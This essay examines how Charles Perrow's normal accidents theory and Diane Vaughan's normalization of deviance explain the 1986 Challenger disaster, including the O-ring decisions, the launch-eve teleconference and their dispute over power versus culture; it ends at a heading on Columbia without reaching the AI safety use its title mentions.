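# Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan on the Challenger disaster: normal accidents, the normalization of deviance, and their use in AI safety

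## The Challenger accident and Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The American sociologists Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger differently. Vaughan argued that people at NASA followed their own rules and gradually came to accept a fault they knew about, and she called the result a normal accident. Perrow, who had coined that term, denied that Challenger was one and thought Vaughan had used culture to explain what should be explained by power.

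### The launch and the Rogers Commission

Challenger lifted off from the Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven people aboard died, including a schoolteacher. A presidential commission investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state.

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. Each was built from stacked segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to keep the hot gas inside. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traced the loss to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. When a booster ignites, the pressure opens a small gap between the metal faces of the joint in about six tenths of a second, and the O-rings must spring back into shape fast enough to keep the gap sealed. Rubber springs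 back more slowly when cold. The Commission found that a compressed O-ring was five times more responsive at 75°F than at 30°F. The air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest point on the joint was probably below freezing. Smoke puffed from the joint within a second of ignition. A flame appeared at about 58 seconds, and the escaping gas then weakened or pierced the external fuel tank. The Commission found that no other part of the shuttle had contributed, and it blamed a faulty joint design that was too sensitive to temperature and several other conditions.

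The Rogers Commission also blamed the way NASA had decided to launch. Contractors first certified their own hardware; Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, certified the boosters. Approval then passed through project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the shuttle program manager in Houston, and an associate administrator at headquarters. The Commission found that the top officials did not know about the recent O-ring damage or the repeated waivers that Marshall's booster manager had issued to let flights go ahead despite it. They also did not know that Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after their managers reversed that advice the night before the launch. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told Rogers they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought the top officials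 would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It faulted Marshall for a habit of keeping serious problems in house, and Thiokol's management for reversing its advice "to accommodate a major customer."

In the simpler account that entered the press and popular memory, managers under schedule pressure knew the danger and took the risk. Vaughan began with a similar view. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), that the Commission's report had made the accident look like a case of "amoral, calculating managers."

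The report only partly supports that story. The story does not fit the officials with the final say, who were unaware of the problem. Of the people lower down, the Rogers Commission wrote that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seem to have believed the O-ring damage was critical. Yet *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's conclusion more harshly, saying that managers at both places had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. Much of the later argument is about whether the managers knew of the hazard or only should have known.

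### Complexity and coupling

Perrow published his theory in *Normal Accidents* in 1984, two years before the Challenger accident. He had developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run can be perfect, as Perrow restates it in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry. Equipment, procedures, operators and designs all fail, so engineers add backups, buffers and alarms. Perrow argued that whether these safeguards are enough depends on two properties of the system.

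One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or unfamiliar ways. *Normal Accidents* illustrates it with a tanker, the Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. Oil seeped from the gashed tank into the pump room next door. The heat there thinned the oil, so it flowed faster and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas and caught fire. The cargo tank affected the engine room only because the two were close together; nobody had designed a link between them. The crew had felt only a slight jar, and when they turned water hoses on the fire, they spread the oil.

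Perrow contrasts this with linear interactions, which follow the expected order of production or are at least easy to see. Most interactions in any system are linear, even in the systems he worried about most. Dick Piccard, in a course review of *Normal Accidents* (2011), estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in those systems, compared with 99 percent in others.

The other property is tight coupling, the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Perrow's standard example is a chemical plant, where reactions are nearly instantaneous and operators cannot pause them while they work out what has gone wrong. Designers of such a system have to build in any buffers or substitutes beforehand, whereas people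 in a loosely coupled system can often improvise them.

Both were present at Three Mile Island. Pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. The emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left shut two days earlier blocked the flow. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel suggested that this valve had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close had been sent. All four failures occurred within thirteen seconds, according to Piccard. Coolant escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water, which made things worse. More than half the core melted. Perrow writes that any one of the four failures alone would have been easy to handle.

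From cases like this, Perrow argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident. In a system with many parts, two or more small failures will sooner or later coincide. When interactions are complex, designers cannot list all the combinations in advance, so the safeguards will miss some. When coupling is also tight, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Careful staff can make the small failures less frequent, but they cannot rule out a fatal combination, because the design makes it possible.

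"Normal" describes only a property of the system, and a normal accident may be very rare. Perrow explains the term in *Normal Accidents*: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." The accidents are rare because they require a particular combination of circumstances.

### Two kinds of accident

Perrow also called a normal accident a "system accident" and distinguished it from the much more common component failure accident. The later dispute over Challenger depends on this distinction. In the definition Piccard quotes, a component failure accident involves one or more failures of a part, unit or subsystem that are "linked in an anticipated sequence," while a system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures." Both start with the failure of some part, but they differ in whether designers and properly trained operators could have expected one failure to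 lead to the next.

The interactions in a system accident are therefore generally (Perrow allows for exceptions) "not only unexpected, but are incomprehensible for some critical period of time." This is partly because people cannot see what is happening, and partly because they see it and do not believe it. An operator whom investigators later fault for a wrong move had no way of knowing the right one at the time. In the purest case, Perrow writes, there are no production pressures and no one, including managers and designers, has done anything seriously wrong. Component failure accidents also differ in that people could have prevented them.

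System accidents are a small minority of accidents. Perrow estimated that a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports US nuclear plants filed each year concerned accidents rather than minor incidents, and that 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them harmless to anyone outside the plant. Whether an accident counts as a system accident therefore does not depend on how much harm it does.

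A complex, tightly coupled system can also have accidents that are not "normal" in Perrow's sense. The Fermi reactor in Michigan was such a system. In 1966 a piece of zirconium sheet tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The builders had added the sheet as a safety device and left it off the blueprints. According to Piccard's summary, Perrow's book classifies this as a component failure accident.

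By the same test, the Challenger accident looks a lot like an anticipated sequence. From December 1982, NASA listed the booster O-rings as "Criticality 1", its label for a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. Three years before the accident, NASA had therefore documented that a failed seal could destroy a shuttle. Perrow later classed the accident as avoidable. The listing doesn't show whether the people involved expected the seal to fail, which is a question about their judgment more than about the machine.

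### Where space missions sit on the chart

Perrow plotted a range of systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along one side and coupling from loose to tight along the other. Some of his placements were these:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
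| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow expected system accidents only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Systems with only one of these properties show why he needed both. When part of a dam gives way, engineers can understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate the failure. A university has many unexpected interactions but survives them, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

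Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident, even though space missions are in that cell. The chart classifies systems, and whether a particular accident is normal depends on his definitions, as the Fermi case shows. A review of *Normal Accidents* in MIT Technology Review (2000) said that Challenger and three other disasters of the 1980s had borne out his warnings perfectly, but he denied that any of the four was a normal accident.

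The placement is open to doubt. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), object that spacecraft designers favor conservative, loosely coupled designs, and that Perrow gave whole industries a single position although designs within them vary widely. They add that the chart is a poor guide to accident rates, since commercial aircraft are very safe, while mining, low on the chart, has always been dangerous. This last point seems weaker than the others, because Perrow was predicting system accidents and attributed most mining accidents to component failure. But he conceded in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, the chart partly assumes what it is meant to explain. He called for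 tests on systems he had not included.

### What Perrow wanted done

Perrow argued that if the danger lies in the design, better management will not remove it. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system. Complex systems need decentralized control, because only the operators on the spot have a chance of making sense of an odd combination of small failures. He doubted that any organization could provide both at once. Extra safety devices would not solve the problem either, because each one adds complexity, and at Fermi a safety device caused the accident.

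Perrow therefore sorted technologies by how much catastrophe they could cause and how costly their alternatives would be. In Piccard's summary, he would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which could cause great catastrophes and have affordable alternatives. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. His argument was political as well as technical, because he held that elites were building these systems while operators, bystanders and future generations carried the risk.

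A rival school, high reliability theory, disputed Perrow's pessimism. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and concluded that organizations could avoid normal accidents through training, constant attention to small problems and making safety a real priority. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, answer that those systems are safe largely because they are loosely coupled, which would make even the school's best cases weak evidence against Perrow. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft well apart so that there is time to correct a mistake.

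Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's conclusion "overly pessimistic." They argue that he considered only redundancy as a means of safety, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Perrow moved at least partway toward this view. In the encyclopedia entry, he lists complete redesign alongside abandoning a technology or scaling it back, and the obstacle he describes is mostly cost. American power reactors grew out of a compact navy design that utilities scaled up for economy, while Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient.

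## Vaughan's account: how rule-following engineers came to accept a known fault

In 1986 Vaughan was writing a book that compared corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She chose NASA as a possible case of misconduct by an organization not run for profit, rather than as a test of Perrow's theory. Her own theory, from earlier research, was that competition and scarcity push organizations to break rules, their structure gives people the opportunity, and regulators fail to deter them. Vaughan (2004) recounts in *Theorizing disaster* that she was wrong to think NASA fit this theory.

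### From misconduct to mistake

Vaughan defined misconduct as breaking rules. The Rogers Commission had reported several violations by the managers in charge of the boosters, some committed years before the accident. In the thirteenth month of her research, she checked the three most controversial against NASA's procedures and found that all three actions complied with the rules. She dropped the misconduct hypothesis and started over, suspecting that decisions that looked deviant to outsiders had seemed ordinary to the people who made them.

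One of her examples is a "launch constraint" that NASA managers placed on the boosters in 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage. NASA used this status for problems serious enough to justify not launching, yet the booster project manager waived it before every remaining flight up to Challenger, without the joint being fixed. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore." Vaughan found that NASA's procedures allowed the shuttle to fly under a launch constraint if engineers did an extra review before each launch. A waiver was the signed record that they had done the review and justified an exception. The manager therefore broke no rule, but the rule itself let NASA keep flying with a grave problem as long as someone repeated the analysis each time.

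The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished by the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words in the charts for other parts of the shuttle, which the Commission had not examined. She also found a 1981 NASA document, written before the first flight, that explained them. The shuttle was experimental, so some risk would remain after engineers had taken every precaution. "Acceptable risk" meant that they had followed the required procedure of taking those precautions and then deciding, before each launch, whether to accept the risk that remained.

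To learn how insiders had understood the boosters, Vaughan reconstructed the decisions made about them from 1977 to 1985. She calls the result a historical ethnography, an attempt to recover from documents of the time how people in an organization made sense of their work. She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents at the National Archives and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people the investigators questioned never testified before the Commission. She also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She waited until 1992 to interview the five key NASA managers, when she knew the history well enough to ask what the Commission had not. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, came out in 1996.

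The Commission had only three months. Its members relied on briefings from their investigators and searched the documents by keyword. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, the Commission called the seven who had opposed launching and none of those in favor. This choice of witnesses probably contributed to the story of reckless managers and ignored engineers.

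NASA's engineers wrote much of Vaughan's evidence to support a recommendation to fly, so it probably records their reasons for confidence better than their private doubts. The interviews partly make up for this, but they took place after the accident, when people had a motive to present their decisions as reasonable.

### The O-ring decisions, 1977 to 1985

Thiokol adapted the booster joint from the Titan III rocket. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the company placed a second O-ring behind the first as a backup.

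Doubts about the joint began before the shuttle flew. The Rogers Commission reported that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, had called the design unacceptable in an October 1977 memo, and concluded that NASA had not accepted its engineers' judgment. Vaughan found that in the original memo, Ray wrote that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable. He listed changes that would make it acceptable and later joined a team that carried them out. Both versions fault the original design, but in Vaughan's, NASA acted on the warning, which helps explain why engineers expected no O-ring damage when flights began.

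They found some in 1981. They identified what they took to be the cause and fixed it, and the next flight came back undamaged. Tests indicated that if the first O-ring failed, the second would seal the joint. On that basis they accepted the risk. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, calls this the critical decision, because the later ones built on it. They followed the same sequence:

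1. Engineers inspecting the boosters after a flight found damage that they had not predicted.
2. They treated it as a sign of increased risk.
3. They used tests and calculations to work out the cause and how much damage the joint could tolerate.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable, which widened the limit of acceptable damage.
5. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, and the engineers counted this as evidence that they had been right.

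Engineers then judged the next damage against the new limit instead of the original expectation that there would be no damage. They came to accept a great deal of erosion without ever deciding to accept that much at once. Vaughan calls this "an incremental descent into poor judgment."

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. People in an organization come to treat as normal what outsiders would consider deviant, or what they would once have considered deviant themselves. At NASA, the deviation was in the hardware, which did not perform as its designers had predicted. Popular accounts can miss this. Columbia Magazine, for example, describes deviations from safety protocols becoming ingrained, but Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had followed the protocols.

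The pattern continued after NASA listed the O-rings in 1982 as a part without a backup. The engineers still based their case for flying on the second O-ring, and further tests seemed to support that case. The listing did little to make the boosters stand out, since more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category.

By 1985 some engineers were writing in stronger terms. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in a memo of "catastrophe" if nobody fixed the joint. Vaughan argues that his colleagues did not read this as an alarm, because the word was an official label for the consequences of a part's failure. To express real worry, they spoke of having "a bad day." She adds that Ray and Boisjoly both considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the eve of the launch.

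That argument works less well for a memo of 22 August 1985 by A.R. Thompson, a design supervisor at Thiokol, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. Thompson wrote plainly that the O-ring problem "has lately become acute" and that flights were continuing. Thompson recommended thicker spacers and a slightly thicker O-ring, starting after the flight due two days later, but did not ask for a halt to flights. So at least one engineer thought the problem urgent and still expected the next shuttle to fly. This fits Vaughan's account better than her reading of the word "catastrophe" does.

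The Rogers Commission's outline of these years resembles Vaughan's. The Commission wrote that managers at NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. But it also wrote that as the problem grew, NASA minimized it in briefings. Vaughan found that managers and engineers had reached their conclusions together, and that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the risk assessments for earlier flights.

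### Why the warnings looked weak

After the accident, the earlier damage looked like an obvious warning. Vaughan's explanation of why it had not looked that way before starts with the shuttle itself, which was a new design that NASA meant to reuse. Engineers therefore expected to find some damage to repair after every flight.

In that context, some signals were mixed because a flight would return with damage, engineers would make a fix, and several undamaged flights would follow. Others were weak because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became frequent and routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was working as they had predicted.

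Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), adds that the engineers saw no pattern in the damage. Most flights had none, and the engineers traced each case to a local cause. She thinks they would have recognized the danger if damage had appeared on every flight or grown suddenly. After the accident, however, two investigators for the Commission, neither of them an engineer, charted O-ring damage against temperature across all the launches and found a clear correlation. Nobody in the group responsible for the boosters had done this. The signals looked mixed partly because the engineers were explaining the damage one flight at a time. According to Vaughan, they knew that the boosters were working but not why, which made them increasingly anxious.

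### The culture of production

Such doubts might have led NASA to stop flying and run more tests. Vaughan argues that NASA kept flying because of what she calls the culture of production, the shared assumption there that people routinely trade off schedule, cost and safety.

She traces it to the end of the Apollo moon program. Under Apollo, Congress had funded NASA fully, and NASA's engineers had done most of the work in house, to exacting technical standards. Then the Vietnam War strained the federal budget. NASA won approval for the shuttle by promising a reusable "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites and experiments. Its budget assumed a launch rate it never achieved. The agency also began using contractors routinely, and many of its engineers moved from working on hardware to supervising contractors and handling paperwork. People working on the shuttle now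 had to satisfy Apollo's technical standards, the schedule and budget, and a growing body of rules, all at once.

Vaughan argues that each of these demands made it easier to keep flying. The technical standards favored numbers over intuition, and the engineers had numbers suggesting that the joint would hold. Concern about cost and schedule discouraged a long halt for tests. Following every rule reassured people that they had done all they could for safety.

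She found this outlook among both managers and engineers and attributed it partly to their common training. Engineers learn to work within budgets and hierarchies and to settle for good-enough designs. A manager on the booster project told her in 1992 that the parachutes had taken up far more of the working day than the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost money, while on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

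NASA sometimes delayed flights despite the pressure to keep to its schedule. It halted flights to repair a cracked fuel duct in the main engine and delayed the Challenger launch three times. The engineers who opposed that launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. But in Vaughan's account, the schedule kept managers from stopping for an ambiguous problem. They would not consider a delay unless the data clearly showed that a part was a serious threat, and the O-ring data never seemed clear enough. Production pressure therefore matters a great deal in her explanation, but it worked mainly by shaping what people thought was reasonable.

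### Structural secrecy and the Flight Readiness Review

Before every launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review. It was deliberately adversarial, with people from outside the group that had done the work trying to find flaws in its analysis. About 150 people took part in the session led by Marshall's director. Yet the review never stopped the shuttle from flying with damaged O-rings.

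The Commission blamed managers for holding back information. Vaughan blames structural secrecy, in which an organization's structure keeps those who oversee a problem from seeing how serious it is, even though no one conceals it. At the lowest level of the review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the ambiguities and conflicting data. Reviewers could challenge only what the booster group presented, and they depended on the same group for the engineering.

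The review could strengthen a mistaken conclusion. When reviewers found a technical problem, engineers fixed it, so the original assessment reached the next level with more data behind it. The reviewers improved the details but did not overturn the belief that the second O-ring would hold. Vaughan writes that the review "ratified" the pattern of flying with damage. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own investigation, concluded that the review was no substitute for engineering analysis and could not stop a flight because of a design flaw the project had already accepted.

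NASA's internal safety organization depended on the agency for authority and money, lost people to budget cuts, and could not run its own tests. An outside panel was independent, but it inspected only occasionally and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and differed from later critics only in how they judged the risk. This is hard to reconcile with the Rogers Commission's finding that top officials did not know about the recent damage. Structural secrecy could explain either their not knowing or their thinking the damage minor, since a brief summary can leave a problem out or make it look minor. The difference matters for judging those officials, because they could have asked more about the damage only if they knew of it.

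### Vaughan's use of Perrow

Late in her book, Vaughan connects these findings with Perrow's theory. She writes that Challenger "can justifiably be classed as a normal accident," a failure of both organization and technology that was "the inevitable product of the two complex systems" (p. 410). Robert Allinson quotes this sentence at the start of his hostile review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998).

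Perrow's theory is about unexpected interactions in technical systems. Vaughan extends it by treating the organization as a second complex system that can produce its own failures. The O-ring was a known weak point, but nobody foresaw how temporary fixes, undamaged flights, short summaries and a tight schedule would combine to make it look safe. Her extension is natural in that respect, since the people involved could not see the interaction while they were part of it.

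Tight coupling fits less well, since NASA had years to deal with the O-rings. "Inevitable" is also stronger than Perrow's claim, which was only that some accident would happen eventually. In another passage that Allinson quotes, Vaughan wrote that the people who decided to launch Challenger probably could not have decided otherwise, given their cultures. Boisjoly objected that she made the engineers sound like puppets.

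Vaughan later treated the disaster as more preventable. In *System Effects*, a 2005 chapter comparing Challenger with the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, she argues that NASA might have prevented both accidents, because a problem that develops over years gives people more chances to intervene.

The chapter shares its title with a 1997 book by the political scientist Robert Jervis about why social systems produce results that nobody intended. Vaughan writes that Jervis drew on Perrow but went further than earlier theorists by studying systems made up of people, who interpret the system and act on their interpretations. He also thought that structure strongly influences people without fully determining what they do, and he paid attention to history, including the order of events.

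The O-ring decisions show why Vaughan had to study how engineers interpreted the evidence over time. In 1981 they expected no erosion and so treated it as a sign of danger, but after seeing it many times they treated it as normal. Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling cannot show that change, because the shuttle's place on it stayed the same. It is less clear how much individual choice matters in Vaughan's account, since she found that NASA kept making the same decisions even as its staff changed.

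Vaughan's 2024 article gives more weight to people's choices. She describes Perrow's contribution as an argument about the parts of technical systems, and credits Jervis with bringing in power, politics and ambition. She compares NASA with American air traffic control. Both were short of money and worked to tight schedules, but only NASA had repeated catastrophes. She gives the controllers much of the credit, because they adapted standard rules and equipment to local conditions and in the 1990s won a legal right to help design new technology. NASA's engineers had less influence over decisions. She concludes that people's choices result from a system's structure and also shape the system.

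The comparison is suggestive, but the technologies differed as well as the organizations. Vaughan points out that airplanes were standardized and the shuttle was experimental. The loose coupling that Dulac and colleagues see in air traffic control could also explain much of the difference, and coupling is already part of Perrow's original theory.

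## Perrow's reply: an avoidable accident and an exercise of power

Perrow disagreed with Vaughan that Challenger was a normal accident. He thought managers had used their power to force the launch through over their engineers' objections, and that Vaughan had mistaken this for culture.

### Was Challenger a normal accident?

Perrow gave his answer in a 1994 article, "The Limits of Safety: The Enhancement of a Theory of Accidents," two years before Vaughan's book came out. Allinson, who cites the article, notes that others who accepted Perrow's theory disagreed with him about Challenger. The organizational theorist Karl Weick, for example, treated the accident as a benchmark case. The essay *Remembering the Shuttle, Forgetting the Loom* quotes a phrase Perrow wrote soon after the accident, "habit of courting disaster," which suggests that he already blamed people for taking avoidable risks.

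Perrow's definition of a normal accident supports his view that Challenger was not one, because it requires failures that interact in ways nobody expected. NASA knew that the O-rings were eroding and had recorded what would happen if a joint failed. Its engineers had also seen a joint nearly fail after cold weather. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, describes a launch in January 1985 that followed three nights of unprecedented cold on the pad. Afterwards, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. They realized they needed data on cold and erosion, but the work had low priority because they thought such cold was unlikely to return.

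The hardware does give some support to the view that Challenger was a normal accident. Perrow wrote that the environment can produce unexpected interactions in any system, because it acts on many parts at once. Cold stiffened both O-rings, so it weakened the backup as well as the primary. Vaughan also thought that outsiders had made the problem look too simple. At a televised hearing, Feynman dropped a piece of O-ring into ice water to show that it lost its spring. In a passage Allinson quotes, Vaughan replied that everyone involved knew that cold hardens rubber. They had been discussing how the timing of the ignition pressure, the movement of the joint, the resilience of the rubber and the backup ring affected one another. The system was also tightly coupled once the boosters were lit, because nobody can shut down a solid rocket.

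But Thiokol's engineers considered these interactions the night before the launch and warned that the joint might not seal. It is hard to call a failure unexpected when engineers warned of it, so Perrow seems to be right about the machine.

Vaughan's case for the term therefore depends on treating the organization as a second complex system. Perrow did not reject extending the term to organizations in principle. In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he praised a study by Scott Snook of West Point, the US military academy, of a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook called it a normal accident "without any failures." Over three years of safe daily flights, the fighter pilots, the helicopter crews and the crew of the radar plane monitoring them had each departed slightly from the written procedures,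 usually to save time or solve a local problem. Each departure was harmless alone, but on the day of the accident they combined so that the pilots misidentified the helicopters and nobody corrected them.

Snook called this process "practical drift." The groups he studied moved away from the written rules, whereas in the normalization of deviance, NASA's engineers followed the rules but changed their judgment of how much damage was acceptable. The accident Snook studied also required several groups to drift separately until their habits were incompatible. Perrow stressed this point, calling the accident a failure of coordination and "not just the normalization of deviance."

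On that view, Challenger was not a normal accident, because the people responsible for the boosters all knew about the erosion and accepted it together. The contrast is not perfectly sharp, since the boosters also involved a contractor, a NASA center and several levels of reviewers who knew different things. Still, widening the term as far as Vaughan did makes it less useful. Most disasters in large organizations have a long history in which reasonable decisions combined badly. If that is enough to make an accident normal, the term no longer separates preventable accidents from those that the design made unavoidable, which was the purpose of Perrow's distinction.

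### The teleconference

Perrow's objection about power concerns the evening of 27 January 1986. The forecast for the next morning was colder than for any earlier launch, and Thiokol's engineers were worried about the O-rings. At 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, 34 people joined a conference call from Thiokol in Utah, the Marshall center in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, but nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, nobody had ever reopened a Flight Readiness Review assessment on the eve of a launch, and there were no rules for doing so.

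Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. They based this on a chart linking cold with O-ring damage, but Boisjoly later testified that he had no data to quantify the link and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base."

Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, repeatedly challenged the recommendation, using the reasons Thiokol had given for earlier flights. A 53-degree limit would also have disrupted the launch schedule. "My God, Thiokol," he said, "when do you want me to launch, next April?"

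Thiokol's managers asked to leave the line and discuss the data among themselves. The discussion in Utah did not produce agreement. A senior vice president who seldom took part in such engineering discussions argued for Marshall's position and urged his colleagues to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." The managers (four of them, according to Allinson) then voted, and the engineers had no vote.

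When Thiokol came back on the line, its managers said they now accepted the risk and would send new charts to support a launch. Someone at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add. Nobody spoke, and the call ended at 11:15 p.m. The astronauts were told that the cold was not a problem.

### Power or culture?

Perrow wrote that the engineers had pounded tables and raised their voices before managers overruled them, which he called an "extraordinary display of power." He gave weight to the accounts of people who later left the organization, and thought that much of Vaughan's own evidence supported his view. He wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," and complained that she had turned a case of managers overruling engineers into one about bureaucratic habit.

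Vaughan thought that the participants fell back on the habits of the Flight Readiness Review because they had no other procedure. In those reviews, engineers had to support their claims with numbers, and managers made the final decision. Normally, those recommending a launch had to show that it was safe. Allinson quotes her explanation that the burden of proof shifted that night because Thiokol had departed from its own earlier position. In her view, the managers and engineers were acting on assumptions they had shared for years.

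The testimony gives some support to both readings. Thiokol engineers who still objected said afterwards that management's authority had intimidated them, which fits Perrow's reading. But they also said they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and that they lacked the numbers to object further, which fits Vaughan's. Perrow conceded that the engineers "fumbled the ball" by failing to arrange their data so that the effect of temperature was hard to dispute.

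The disagreement was not simply between engineers and managers. Vaughan found that some of the working engineers on the call favored launching, although Allinson writes that the engineers who knew about the O-rings were unanimous in opposing it. Thiokol's managers were under pressure as well, because NASA was their customer. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that they were unwilling to be responsible for a delay and were also swayed by Marshall's argument.

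Power seems to explain better how the decision changed, since the managers could vote without the engineers. It explains less well why the managers thought the launch was safe enough, or why some of the engineers who objected had supported earlier flights with damaged O-rings. Vaughan explains both better in her account of the previous nine years, which takes up most of her book. Perrow's objection is therefore strongest for the last few hours before the launch.

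Perrow and Vaughan may disagree partly about what counts as power. In *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, Dekker and Nyce (2013) argue that safety research has mostly neglected power or treated it as a possession that some people use against others. They want researchers to also look for it in accepted procedures and in the way people talk about safety. The vote in Utah is an example of power as a possession. The requirement to support concerns with numbers could be an example of the other kind, since it weakened the engineers' case without anyone giving an order.

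Some of Perrow's general complaint has held up well. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) reviewed the literature on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organization treats signs of danger. She found that its advocates hardly ever mentioned power, conflict or inequality, and often made the lowest-ranking workers responsible for safety. But she made an exception of Vaughan, whom she credited with writing at length about how hierarchy makes it hard for people to persuade their superiors. This suggests that Perrow's charge was too sweeping, even if Vaughan's emphasis in 1996 was on culture.

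Vaughan was more explicit about power after the Columbia accident. She worked on the investigation's staff and lists the chapter of its report comparing the two accidents as her own work. That chapter includes the sentence "Structure and hierarchy represent power and status," and describes the obstacles facing the engineers as political and organizational. In her own 2005 chapter, Vaughan criticized the Rogers Commission for not mentioning managers' power over engineers, which she said had stifled the engineers' input in crucial decisions. Her criticism is close to Perrow's point but is not a direct reply to him, since the 2005 chapter cites only the 1984 edition of his book and does not discuss the afterword.

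### Did Vaughan excuse the managers?

Allinson, a philosopher who had written a book on disasters and management ethics, objected to Vaughan's account on moral grounds. He thought she had portrayed the people at NASA and Thiokol as cogs in a machine who could not have acted differently and so were not to blame. He was especially angry at her use of the word "mistake," as in "Following rules, doing their jobs, they made a mistake," because he thought it made the deaths of seven people sound like a slip.

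Against this, he listed choices he thought NASA could have made differently. By his account, NASA picked the booster design that ranked lowest of four on engineering, flew the shuttle without an escape system, and did not tell the astronauts about the O-ring problem. Allinson also used Vaughan's evidence against her, quoting her statement that top officials had "purposefully weakened the internal safety system." He accepted that the rules did not require the middle managers to report the engineers' objections to their superiors, but thought they should have gone beyond the rules in an emergency.

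Some of this is unfair. A mistake can be terrible, and explaining why people made a decision does not excuse it. Allinson's comparison with the Nuremberg trials also ignores the difference between people who intend to kill and people who misjudge a risk. But he had a strong point about the burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a launch is certain to fail, so asking the engineers to show that it was unsafe set them an impossible task. Vaughan's explanation of why the burden shifted does not justify shifting it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later criticized the same reversal, in the chapter that Vaughan lists as her own work.

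That chapter is also where she comes closest to answering Allinson, although it does not name him. It states that studying the context of a decision "does not mean that individuals are not responsible and accountable." It argues that NASA could not solve its problems simply by removing people. The managers responsible for the Challenger decisions had moved to other jobs or retired early, and the same kind of failure happened again.

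Vaughan describes an incident that shows another danger in looking for individuals to blame. After she gave a talk at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why replacing a Challenger engineer and a Columbia engineer was not the solution. Both engineers had tried hard to prevent an accident and had backed down when managers opposed them.

This answers part of Allinson's charge but leaves open whether the managers on the call could have decided otherwise, which Vaughan had doubted in 1996. If she still thought they probably could not have, it would be hard to say in what sense they were responsible.

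### Columbia and the question of inevitability

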